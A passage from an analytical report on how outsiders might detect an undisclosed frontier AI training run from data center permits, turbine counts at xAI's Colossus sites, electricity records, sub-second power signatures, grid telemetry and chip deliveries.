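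Permits for large data centers are also too common to raise suspicion. The research firm Cleanview counts more than 1,300 data centers operating in the United States and another 2,231 planned or in development, according to CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*. About 100 of the operating centers can draw at least 100 MW.

### Stargate Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows how well several records can complement one another. Epoch AI's six estimates, mentioned earlier, were for this site. The 2024 impact report from Crusoe, the developer, gave both the site's power capacity and its number of chips.

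Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. It chose 147 MW, which it considered the most trustworthy and consistent figure, over the midpoint of about 165 MW. That is sensible, because a reported capacity and a count of fans can be wrong for different reasons, and an average would give a poor source as much weight as a good one.

To convert this into computing capacity, assume a PUE of 1.4 and a building that contains only GB200s:

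$$\frac{147 \text{ MW}}{1.4} \times 1{,}210 \approx 127{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

The lowest estimate of power would give 120,000 chips and the highest 164,000. The 100-day run of 5e26 FLOP needs 84,000 chips at 8-bit precision, so it would fit in one building on any of the estimates. At 16-bit precision it needs 167,000, slightly more than even the highest estimate allows. Whether the run fits in one building therefore depends more on its numerical precision, which no permit would record, than on which of the six sources is right.

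The six sources are also less independent than they look. A company's public figure, its permit application and the size of its substation may all derive from one engineering plan, so estimates based on them would all be too high if the company later installed less equipment than planned. A recent image of the cooling units would reveal the error.

### Colossus in Memphis and Southaven

Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, left a much messier record. In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that the company would build "the world's largest supercomputer" in the city. The company soon began installing gas turbines there, and residents were the first to notice them. On 1 August the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that later went to court over the turbines, asked the county health department for any permits, and the department found none.

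The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* recounts what followed. It is one side's account of a legal dispute, but most of its dates and counts are easy to check. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs from 9 April showed 35 at the site, which was later called Colossus 1. The mayor said that only 15 were running, but thermal images from 24 April showed more than 30 in operation. The county approved the permit for 15 in July.

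The Federation of American Scientists' statement that xAI had permission for 15 turbines in spring 2025 seems to confuse the application with the permit. The difference matters to anyone using permits as evidence, because in April 2025 no permit was in force and the only formal document, the application, listed fewer than half of the 35 turbines on site. *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* (De Chant, 2025) reported that the 35 turbines could together produce up to 421 MW.

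The same thing happened on a larger scale across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 MZX Tech, an xAI affiliate with an unfamiliar name, bought a former power plant site there, close to xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. The law center says the first public sign of turbines running at the site was noise, which neighbours began complaining about in November. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* later reported on thermal drone footage of the plant. In January 2026 xAI applied for a permit for 41 permanent turbines, and Mississippi regulators granted it in March.

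That permit did not cover the temporary turbines already at Southaven. Mississippi's environmental regulator considered them portable and therefore exempt, although the federal Environmental Protection Agency had said in January that even temporary turbines need permits if they exceed the emissions limits. Most of the plant was therefore missing from the permit record but appeared in the regulator's correspondence.

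For *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*, Reuters obtained emails between the regulator and the company's consultants through a public records request. The emails showed 59 unpermitted turbines for Colossus 2, while the company had acknowledged 27 as of January. Two of the 59 were at another site, which Reuters could not locate. By July, regulators counted 69 temporary turbines at Southaven with a capacity of about 1,775 MW, according to Gaffney in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*. Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* that the permit for the 41 permanent turbines survived a challenge in November.

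Even the correct number of turbines gives only a rough idea of the number of chips. Epoch AI puts the IT power of Colossus 2 at 946 MW, or about 1,320 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. The turbines could generate 1,775 MW, about a third more. Some are presumably spares, and others may be for later growth, since Musk announced two more data centers at Southaven in the autumn of 2026. An analyst who converted all 1,775 MW into working chips would have overestimated the computing capacity.

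The records revealed least about what the computers were doing. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which had more than 300 MW and roughly 220,000 chips, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. The companies said the capacity would serve subscribers to Anthropic's Claude models (Çakmak, 2026, *SpaceX to give Anthropic access to Colossus AI data center*). A site intended mainly for Musk's model, Grok, would therefore run inference for a competitor. The air permit allowed 15 turbines both before and after the deal, so it did not show this change in use.

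The reported reasons for the deal were also invisible from outside. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's account that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of communication delays and mismatched chips. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* also attributes the move partly to the mix of chip types. An analyst who concluded from the cluster's size that it must be for training would have correctly identified the original plan but not how the cluster was used.

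The evidence that Colossus 2 is used for training is Musk's statement in May that it was training the next generation of Grok. But the agreement with Anthropic covers capacity at both sites, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese summary of SpaceX's stock-market filing and reporting by Reuters. The gas burned in Southaven may therefore power both Grok's training and inference for Anthropic's customers, and counting turbines cannot show how much goes to each.

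### What on-site generation hides

SpaceXAI built its own power supply because the grid could not deliver enough electricity in time. Many other developers are doing the same. The Better Data Center Project, which tracks the industry's energy use and emissions, has identified 177 GW of planned gas capacity for data centers that would generate their own power. Its *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of the power at Anthropic's known sites will come from on-site gas plants.

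A site that generates all its own power from gas has no utility meter, needs no new power line that a utility must justify to its regulator, and adds nothing to the grid's total load. Koopmanschap and Barten list off-grid power as a relatively simple way to evade monitoring of electricity consumption. The lack of records may be temporary, because Epoch AI finds that nearly all large data centers eventually connect to the grid. In the meantime, a half-built substation may show that a connection is coming.

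It leaves other evidence, however. Turbines are loud and hot, need a gas supply, and emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. In the United States, a plant that could emit more than 100 short tons of such a pollutant a year needs a federal clean-air permit. Reuters calculated from the manufacturers' figures that 30 of the Southaven turbines could emit nearly 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 83 tons each, if they ran at 80% of capacity.

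A smaller secret site, built for the run of 5e26 FLOP on a mixture of Nvidia chips, would need 88 MW of IT power and perhaps 105 to 125 MW for the whole facility. The turbines at Southaven average about 26 MW, so the site would need about five. At 83 tons each, they could emit roughly 400 tons a year, four times the threshold. Pollution controls could reduce that considerably, and an exemption for temporary equipment could again keep the turbines out of the permit files. But a company that left the grid to avoid attention might well attract more from neighbours and the air regulator.

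Air pollution around a site is weaker evidence. A study that *Time* reported in August 2025 used NASA data and found about 3% more nitrogen dioxide in the Memphis area after xAI arrived. An increase that small in a large city could have several causes, and it would not show how much electricity one site generated.

Permits can also be public without anyone connecting them to the right customer. The Better Data Center Project reports that Anthropic had contracted for 15 GW of computing capacity by October 2026, but the project could tie only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of it to specific sites. The remaining 5.4 to 9.1 GW is not necessarily secret, since much of it may not exist yet and some may be in buildings whose public permits name a landlord or subsidiary.

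### Whether consumption reveals training

A site's electricity use would be much more useful as evidence if it differed between training and inference, and there is some reason to expect that it does. A training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, while customers send fewer queries at night. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training's hourly electricity use to the steady load of a large factory, and predicts that inference will follow a daily and weekly cycle.

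Engineers measure the steadiness of electricity demand by the load factor, which is the average load divided by the highest. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) used software from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to generate a representative day for each type of workload. The load factor was 98.7% for training, 92.3% for inference and 95.4% for a mixture. The software generates each pattern from its user's settings, so these figures mostly reflect what the user expected rather than measured demand. Even so, the difference between training and inference is modest, because the average load on the inference day was less than 8% below the peak.

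The difference looks smaller still in data from a working fleet. In 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released records of 155,410 chips over 185 days, covering training, inference for customers, inference with no customer waiting, and development. The records contain no power readings, so Li estimated the power for each hour from the type of work and how busy the chips were, which gave an average of 55.8 MW for the whole facility.

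Within a day, the gap between the highest and lowest hour averaged only 6.1% of that. If a typical day's average lies halfway between its extremes, the daily load factor is about 97%. That is as close to the simulated training day as to the simulated mixture, so an outsider with this fleet's hourly readings would have struggled to tell whether it served any customers.

One reason for the flatness is that chips waiting for requests still use a lot of electricity. Li estimates that this minimum draw for customer inference, which does not fall at night, was about 14% of the fleet's IT power. Li's model assumes the size of this minimum, though, so a real meter might have shown a larger daily swing.

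Over the whole period the load was much less steady, with a load factor of 82%. Power use rose in steps from 46 MW in the first week to 64 MW in the last, as Alibaba added capacity. Someone looking for a secret training run could easily have mistaken one of those steps for the start of a training run.

Training and inference do differ in power use when measured separately. In cloud data centers, Patel and colleagues found that training came within about 3% of the available power at its peaks, while inference stayed about 21% below. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and adds measurements of H100 servers taken ten times a second. Modeling a whole facility required scaling these up by simulation, because large cloud companies rarely disclose their loads.

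An outsider could use the gap between 3% and 21% only if they knew a site's maximum power to within a few per cent, and an estimate from cooling equipment can easily be wrong by 40%. A site that appeared to run 20% below its maximum might be serving customers or training on fewer chips than the analyst thought.

Several kinds of work also blur the distinction between training and inference:

- **Internal inference** need not follow customers' waking hours. Software agents that write code or run experiments for a company's own staff can work all night.
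- **Batch work** can wait. A company can run it when customers are asleep, which fills the nightly dip that would have revealed inference.
- **Reinforcement learning** includes a lot of inference, as explained earlier, but the training program requests the answers at all hours.

Other industries have steady loads too. Cryptocurrency mines run chips that repeat the same calculation around the clock. In a 2024 count cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cold stores can also draw a nearly constant load. Most of these are easy to recognise on a visit or in a photograph, but a converted bitcoin mine looks much like an AI data center and may have the same power connection.

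Monthly and annual totals contain even less information than hourly readings. The smaller run would draw about 66 MW of IT power on average, which could come from 88 MW of equipment at 75% of its maximum or 110 MW at 60%. Over 100 days, the run would use about 158 GWh. An annual bill for that amount could reflect a 100-day run followed by an empty building, or a service that drew 18 MW all year. Monthly bills would distinguish the two, but neither kind of bill shows what the chips were computing.

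The change would be even harder to see on a large campus. Suppose a company switched 88 MW of equipment at New Carlisle from inference to training, and the load on those chips rose by 10% of their capacity. The increase of 8.8 MW would be less than 1% of the campus's 1,037 MW, which is smaller than the normal variation within a day at Alibaba.

Suppose that 90% of sites with a secret training run have a steady load, as do 75% of sites without one. Observing a steady load then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which raises a 10% probability of a secret run to about 12%. Readings taken every second or faster might be stronger evidence, because the chips in a training run tend to pause and resume together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tries to detect this pattern.

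Electricity totals are more useful for ruling something out. If an employee says a particular building hosted the whole run, but its complete electricity records, including any on-site generation, show an average of only 10 MW during those months, the claim is wrong about the building or the size of the run. Monthly water records can help date heavy use at sites with evaporative cooling, as they did at a data center in Iowa, but water use, like electricity use, depends on how hard the chips work and not on what they compute.

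### Official energy figures

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation require operators to report annually on each data center with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, except those used only for defence or civil protection. The reports include installed IT power, total electricity consumption and water use. An EU site with 88 MW of equipment would have more than 170 times the threshold, so its operator would be legally required to report it unless the site was exempt.

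Under the EU rules as adopted in 2024, the public database gives totals for each country and for the EU, while the figures for each site remain confidential. An official with access to the site figures could check whether a named site used enough electricity for the alleged run. But the figures are annual, and operators do not have to report training and inference separately.

The US Energy Information Administration publishes monthly and annual electricity sales by state, utility and broad class of customer. A data center is normally counted as commercial or industrial, along with thousands of other customers. A new 100 MW load adds about 72 GWh a month, roughly as much as 90,000 homes use. That increase may be noticeable in a small utility's sales, but in a large utility's it would be indistinguishable from ordinary changes due to weather and business activity.

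In early 2024, the EIA also tried to make cryptocurrency miners report their electricity consumption, but it dropped the emergency survey within weeks, after members of the industry sued. The agency's count of 137 mining sites relied on other sources. A common estimate is that US data centers as a whole used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. Vercellino and colleagues explain that the study behind this estimate calculated it from the amount and type of equipment rather than from meter readings. They also cite a review of 258 estimates of data center energy use, which found that the methods varied widely in rigour and transparency.

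The smaller run would use about 0.2 TWh, including cooling and other building loads. That is roughly 0.1% of the 2023 total, far too little to notice in a national figure that is an estimate.

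## Power measurements that distinguish training from inference

Power readings taken several times a second might distinguish a training run from a busy inference service, which hourly readings cannot do. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate and wait in unison, so their power use rises and falls about once a second, a rhythm that inference lacks. Several research groups report accuracies above 95% when they use differences like this to identify training. However, the main test on a whole site's power used simulated data, and the tests on real hardware needed access to the chips.

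### The power cycle of training

Training proceeds in steps called iterations. In each iteration, every chip uses its own share of a batch of data to calculate how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results so that they all begin the next iteration with the same parameters. None can continue until the slowest has finished. A chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and much less while it waits.

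*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes power readings from a large training job on H100 servers. Most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles per second. The paper adds that a cycle can take tens of seconds in some jobs.

Estimates of the size of the power swing differ. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI servers, gives the example of 50,000 chips that draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. At that ratio, the 84,000 H100s needed for a run of 5e26 FLOP would swing between 59 and 12 MW. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume an average drop of only 30%, or about 18 MW for the same chips. The lower figure seems more realistic for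 a whole site because chips can do some of their communicating while they compute, and the cooling system keeps running between iterations.

Power use during inference is irregular because customers' requests arrive irregularly. A server adds new requests to its batch and removes finished ones at every step, so its workload keeps changing. Separate groups of chips serve different customers without waiting for one another, so their fluctuations partly cancel. If 100 independent groups each fluctuate by 40% of their average power, their total fluctuates by only about 4%, because independent variations add up with the square root of the number of groups. But if all 100 groups drop by 30% at once, the total drops by 30%.

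### Detecting the cycle in a site's total power

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, tested whether a meter outside the company's control could detect this cycle. They simulated five-minute power recordings with Ko and Zhu's model. One training run accounted for 90% of the AI load at its peak in half of the recordings, and inference took its place in the rest. The remaining 10% always consisted of small training jobs, so the detector had to distinguish the large run's cycle from several weaker ones.

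Real training runs speed up and slow down, which makes them hard to detect by the obvious method of looking for a single frequency at which the power varies unusually strongly. One overheated chip or congested cable can slow every iteration for seconds or hours. The variation then spreads over many frequencies, so none stands out.

Kimpson and his co-authors instead used a method for tracking drifting signals that comes from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of the variation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in each frame. It then finds the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

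$$V = \frac{1}{36}\,\max_{k_1,\dots,k_{36}}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{36} L_j(k_j) \;-\; \sum_{j=2}^{36} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right]$$

$k_j$ is the number of the frequency chosen in frame $j$, and $L_j(k_j)$ is the logarithm of the variation at that frequency divided by the median for the frame. The second sum subtracts one point for each step to a neighbouring frequency, so the path can follow a slow drift but loses points if it jumps between random peaks. Even a recording without a large run has a best path, but its score is usually low. One inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

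At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected essentially every run whose frequency drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% of those with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% of those with 0.4 Hz.

With a detection rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 96, which would raise a 10% probability to 91%. This is far stronger evidence of what the chips are doing than any image or permit can provide. It supports only the claim that a large synchronised run is under way, and only if real sites resemble the simulated ones.

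The meter has to be fast enough. If it averages power over a period of $\tau$ seconds, a cycle of frequency $f$ shrinks to a fraction

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|$$

of its true size. For a one-second cycle, half-second averages keep 64% of the swing. One-second averages remove it completely, because each contains exactly one high phase and one low phase. In the simulation, detection was still 94% with half-second averages but fell to 32% with one-second averages. A meter that took only one reading a second detected 33%.

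The study therefore sets a minimum of two readings a second (2 Hz), each averaged over no more than half a second. This minimum is slightly optimistic because the simulated meter had no filter to remove variations too fast for its sampling rate. Some meters do, and one with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

### False alarms over a long run

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a site with no large training run would produce about three false alarms a day, and 288 over a 100-day investigation. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day would be 94%. A single alarm is not proof of a training run, because every data center would eventually produce one.

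The study sets a threshold for the whole run. It compares each window with 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large run. If a share $p$ of those score at least as high as the window, it gets a factor of $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, and the test multiplies the factors together as the day goes on. The test raises an alarm only when the product exceeds 1,000.

An ordinary window, with $p$ at 0.5, has a factor of 0.71 and reduces the product. A window in the top 1% has a factor of 5, and one that scores higher than all 5,000 has a factor of about 35. Two of these in a row would raise the product from 1 to 1,250, so a strong signal could trigger the alarm within ten minutes. Without a run, the factors average 1, and a theorem in probability implies that the product has at most a one in a thousand chance of reaching 1,000, however long the test continues. Simulating 2,000 days without a large run produced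 three false alarms, roughly what the theorem allows.

That guarantee assumes that false alarms in different windows are unrelated. At a real site, a cooling pump or scheduled job that resembled training in one window would probably do so in the next, and the product would rise quickly. The site would also need its own comparison windows, from a period known to have had no large run. Such a period may be hard to find if the company's word is in dispute. One alternative is to construct artificial comparison recordings from the measurements.

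The day-long test still detected at least 87% of runs when simulated operators tried to disguise them. In small-scale training experiments, the disguise required 93 to 267% more computation.

### Experiments at the chip

Real measurements exist for individual chips and small servers. The table sets the main experiments beside the simulation.

| Study | What it measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
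| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Total power of a site, 20 readings a second | Simulated; 200 five-minute recordings with a large run and 200 without at each setting | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200, 10 million readings a second | 930 five-second recordings; 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% sorted correctly as training, inference or other |
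| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings reported by the chip, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% sorted correctly as training or not, 3.06% false alarms |
| Kimpson | Current into one H200, about 200,000 readings a second | 23.4 hours of recordings | All 188 hidden episodes detected, one false alarm in 8.8 hours |

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip. They tested their program on previously unseen language models, which makes the 97% result more convincing.

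The program could not rely on the site-wide power cycle, which comes from chips waiting for one another, because it measured only a single chip. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power at the end of each iteration, when the chip updates the model's parameters and is limited by the speed of its memory. The program worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, though that was still about 39,000 a second. Five-second recordings were long enough because every one made during training contained at least one complete update. A recording of that length might contain none in a frontier run with iterations of ten seconds or more.

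*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that recognises training without a separate probe. It uses once-a-second readings of power use, temperature, memory use and data traffic, which Nvidia chips already report. The sample included 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 of other kinds, on hardware ranging from a laptop to an eight-chip server. The program recognised 98.9% of the training runs, and was about 32 times as likely to flag a training run as a non-training run (a likelihood ratio of about 32). Its accuracy was above 90% when transferred between different types of data center chip.

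These readings pass through software that the company controls, so an outsider could rely on them only if the hardware prevented the company from altering them. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install it inside the building and protect it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a program that learns only what permitted work looks like (generating text, reading prompts and idling) and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. In tests, the hidden training episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds.

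The program's reliability depends heavily on what the initial recording includes. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, a fault an inspector would notice. But if the recording accidentally included training, the program could later miss training without any warning. The experiment also used only one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

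None of these error rates can be applied directly to a cluster. If each chip raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, an inspector monitoring 200 chips would get about 23 an hour. The inspector could ignore isolated alarms and wait for many chips to trigger one together, as they would in a large run. But the chips would also raise false alarms together if they were all running the same unusual inference job.

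### What grid records show about real sites

Published recordings of an identified training run's power draw at the site's grid connection are hard to find. Ko and Zhu wrote in 2025 that measurements from the newest data centers were not public, and based their model on published studies of smaller systems. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* adds its own model of inference, which nobody has checked against a real service.

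Grid companies have recorded large power swings from computing loads, but not all of them look like training. In a webinar, CIGRE USNC (2025), the American branch of an international association of grid engineers, listed incidents up to May 2025, including one oscillation from a computing load in Texas and one from a data center on Dominion Energy's network. In slides about large loads on the Texas grid, Yazdanpanah (2025) describes a swing of about 50 MW at roughly 23 Hz. That is more than ten times faster than any cycle the tracker looks for, and Yazdanpanah only speculates about the cause.

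Vanfretti (2026) analysed power swings at a Dominion substation that supplies a data center. The swings were noticed after a nearby power line failed, and specialists with good data at first attributed them to grid instability. Records over a longer period suggested that the data center's own load was cycling repeatedly. Identifying which computation causes a swing is even harder than finding where the swing comes from.

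Several ordinary activities can produce a cycle near one second. Inference can be regular when a company runs a large batch of test questions, or when it dedicates some servers to reading prompts and keeps them constantly busy. Kimpson and his co-authors measured a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz in an Nvidia A100 chip, caused by the chip's own power controls. An inspector could list such cycles for each site, but would need access to the equipment.

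The tracker can also miss training. It searches only between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, while Choukse and colleagues report that some jobs have cycles of tens of seconds, or less than 0.1 Hz. Longer frames would let it search lower frequencies. Runs in which the chips do not wait for one another are harder to detect, because they may have no common cycle. The simulation did not include reinforcement learning, which involves a large share of inference, and there is no good reason to assume the same detection rate for it.

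On a large campus, the rest of the load makes a training run's power swings harder to detect. The simulated tracker worked even when the training run's share of the AI load was 20%. A run of 5e26 FLOP at New Carlisle would have a share of about 10%, lower than any share in the study. If the power draw of its 88 MW of equipment dropped by 30% in each cycle, the swing would be 26 MW, or 2.5% of the campus's IT power. This might still be detectable if everything else were irregular inference. If the campus also hosted a larger, publicly announced run, the tracker would probably detect that run instead.

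### Batteries and power smoothing

Companies have strong reasons unrelated to secrecy to remove these swings. Power swings of tens of megawatts can occur at the natural frequencies of transmission lines and of the turbine shafts in power stations, and in bad cases damage them. According to Choukse and colleagues, a utility may limit both how quickly a site's load changes and how much it varies at frequencies between about 0.1 and 20 Hz. That range includes the whole band the tracker searches.

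Operators can meet such limits by giving the chips meaningless calculations while they wait. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that does this on a large training cluster of GB200 chips. It reports that the pulses disappeared and training slowed by less than 3%. The cluster's ordinary rack sensors average over one second and log a value every few seconds. If those sensors were used to check for pulses, a faster meter might still have detected some.

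Energy storage can have the same effect without the wasted calculations. NVIDIA says the energy-storing power supply it sells for its GB300 systems reduces peak demand on the grid by up to 30%. With *EasyRider*, a sudden 80% drop in a rack's power would reach the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds.

Partial smoothing might do little to prevent detection. Google Cloud says that changes to the software that prepares programs for its chips reduced power fluctuations by nearly 50% in a test. In the simulation, halving the swing near the training frequency lowered the tracker's detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90 to 100% of the variation around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz lowered the rate to between 45 and 63%. The study did not model storage large enough to flatten the load completely, which by the study's own account would leave nothing for an outside meter to detect.

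An inspector with access could put a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. For anyone who can measure power only at the grid connection, smoothing mainly makes a negative result weaker evidence against a run. If no sites smoothed their power, a negative result from a test that detects 96% of runs would reduce a 10% probability of a run to about 0.5%. If half of all sites smoothed their power and the test detected only 10% of runs there, the same result would reduce the probability to only about 5%.

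### Who already records power this finely

| Record | Frequency | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility scheduling data | Every 5 to 15 minutes | No |
| Grid control-room data | Once a second | No |
| Rack sensors at the GB200 cluster above | One-second averages, logged every few seconds | No |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 times a second in one Texas recording | Yes |
| Fault recorder | 20 times per cycle of alternating current, or 1,200 a second, in another | Yes, if it saved the period in question |

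Grid companies install phasor measurement units to monitor the stability of the network. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for the US Department of Energy, found these units highly effective for power swings of about 0.1 to 2 Hz, which covers the training cycle, but less accurate for faster ones. Fault recorders capture much more detail, but continuous storage creates so much data that utilities often save only the moments around a disturbance, so they might have no fault-recorder data from a training run that caused none.

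The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, and Dominion Energy in Virginia have each recorded at least one large computing load at sufficiently fine resolution, but they may not have such recordings for every data center. NASPI (2026), an industry group for this kind of monitoring, advises measuring a large load at the point where it joins the grid and notes that ERCOT classifies loads of 75 MW or more as large. A separate site for the 5e26 FLOP run, at 105 to 125 MW, would meet that threshold if it were in Texas and connected to the grid.

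Grid operators are becoming more interested in these measurements because some utilities are proposing limits on data center oscillations. Such limits would probably lead to more instruments at large sites and more smoothing of their power draw, so outsiders could have better records of a weaker signal.

Control-room data might still be useful for a run spread over several campuses. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose checking whether the loads at different substations vary together. Their index is the share of the total variation that a single common pattern explains. For $N$ substations with an average correlation of $\rho$, and equal correlation between every pair, it equals

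$$\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}$$

With three substations, the index is 0.33 if they vary independently, 0.67 at a correlation of 0.5, and 1 if they move exactly together. Standard alarms would miss this correlation because they check each substation separately. A high index would suggest that distant sites were working on one job, which satellite images cannot show.

The method has worked only in a simulated grid with three data centers. It looks for disturbances shared across sites that last 10 to 30 seconds. It does not look for the one-second cycle, which readings taken once a second would not capture reliably. Chaudhary and colleagues also assume that power jumps while chips communicate, but Choukse and colleagues measured a drop. The index would work either way because it depends only on power use at the sites rising and falling together, but the disagreement is a reason to test the method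 on real data.

### From a training cycle to an undisclosed run

Even a perfect detector of training would provide little evidence of a secret run at a company that also trains openly. Suppose a meter at one of the company's main sites has a 96% chance of detecting a training cycle if the secret run exists, and a 90% chance if it does not, because the company is usually training something there. Detecting a cycle then has a likelihood ratio of 1.07, which raises a 10% probability of a secret run to 10.6%.

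The same detection would be important at a site that the company had said was used only to serve customers, or during a period when it had promised not to train. For example, the companies involved said that Colossus 1 would serve Claude subscribers, so a strong and persistent training cycle there would call for an explanation. It would not necessarily contradict them, because a company can train models and serve customers in the same building.

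Start dates could make the evidence more specific. The length of an iteration depends on the model, the amount of data in each batch and the arrangement of the chips, so power draw will often cycle at a new frequency when a new run begins. If an employee said that a run had begun on a particular day, and a power record made before the allegation showed a new cycle starting that day, coincidence would be fairly unlikely. The chance would be about 1 in 30 if the site started one new cycle a month. Nobody seems to have tested this on real data. A match would support only the claim that the employee knew when a run started, and the company might say the run was an ordinary experiment or an early stage of a model it had already announced.

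The size of the power swing roughly indicates how much equipment is running. A 26 MW swing could come from 88 MW of equipment whose power draw drops by 30% in each cycle, or from 33 MW whose draw drops by 80%.

An inspector would need something like an audit to find undeclared training among declared training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a company declare its workloads, that inspectors rerun samples of them on trusted chips, and that power meters help check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. The company would need to explain any large remainder. The meters could be added to existing data centers, but the report lists unsolved technical problems, including how to predict how much power a given workload should use.

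The remaining power could be enough for a secret training run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation a power record allows. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes total energy as only a weak limit when the operator is trying to hide something. On a campus with 1,037 MW of IT power, a 10% accounting error would be about 104 MW, more than enough for the 5e26 FLOP run.

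## Chip deliveries and ownership

Very few companies can make the chips that a training run needs. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes with them. Outsiders can therefore estimate fairly well how many AI chips exist. Finding out who received them is harder, and finding out what the owners do with them is harder still. Deliveries are mainly evidence for the first two of the six claims, that the capacity exists and that this company controls it.

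### From the factory to the data center

A chip starts as part of a silicon wafer at TSMC. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes the next step, a packaging process called CoWoS that joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The chip's designer, usually Nvidia, then sells most of its chips to server assemblers such as Supermicro and Dell, which build the servers and send them, sometimes through a distributor, to the company that will install them.

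| Step | Record it leaves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | Wafer orders and output | TSMC and the chip designer; TSMC publishes revenue by type of wafer |
| Memory | Orders and output | Three memory makers, which publish some sales figures |
| Sale by the designer | Invoices; revenue by quarter | The designer; only the totals are public |
| Server assembly | Orders, with the buyer's name | The assembler and the buyer |
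| Shipping | Customs declarations, export licences | Carriers and governments, often in confidence |
| Installation | Inventories, service records | The owner, and sometimes the chip designer |

Most public records of chip deliveries are totals from the early steps of the supply chain. The records that link a particular chip to a particular building come from later steps, and nearly all of them are private. Nvidia's accounts don't show where its chips end up because, as Epoch AI explains, the company counts a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler.

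### Estimating how many chips exist

Nvidia seldom says how many chips it has sold, so Epoch AI works backwards from the company's revenue. For each type of chip in each quarter:

$$\text{chips sold} = \frac{\text{revenue from AI computing} \times \text{share from this type}}{\text{average price}}$$

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from its new Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts the price of the first main Blackwell model at $33,000 to $42,000. If all the revenue came from chips at those prices, Nvidia sold between 260,000 and 330,000 of them.

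Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total was only 2% too low, but its Blackwell count was 15% too low. The Hopper estimate is also weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems, because Epoch AI had adjusted its price assumptions in light of Huang's figures.

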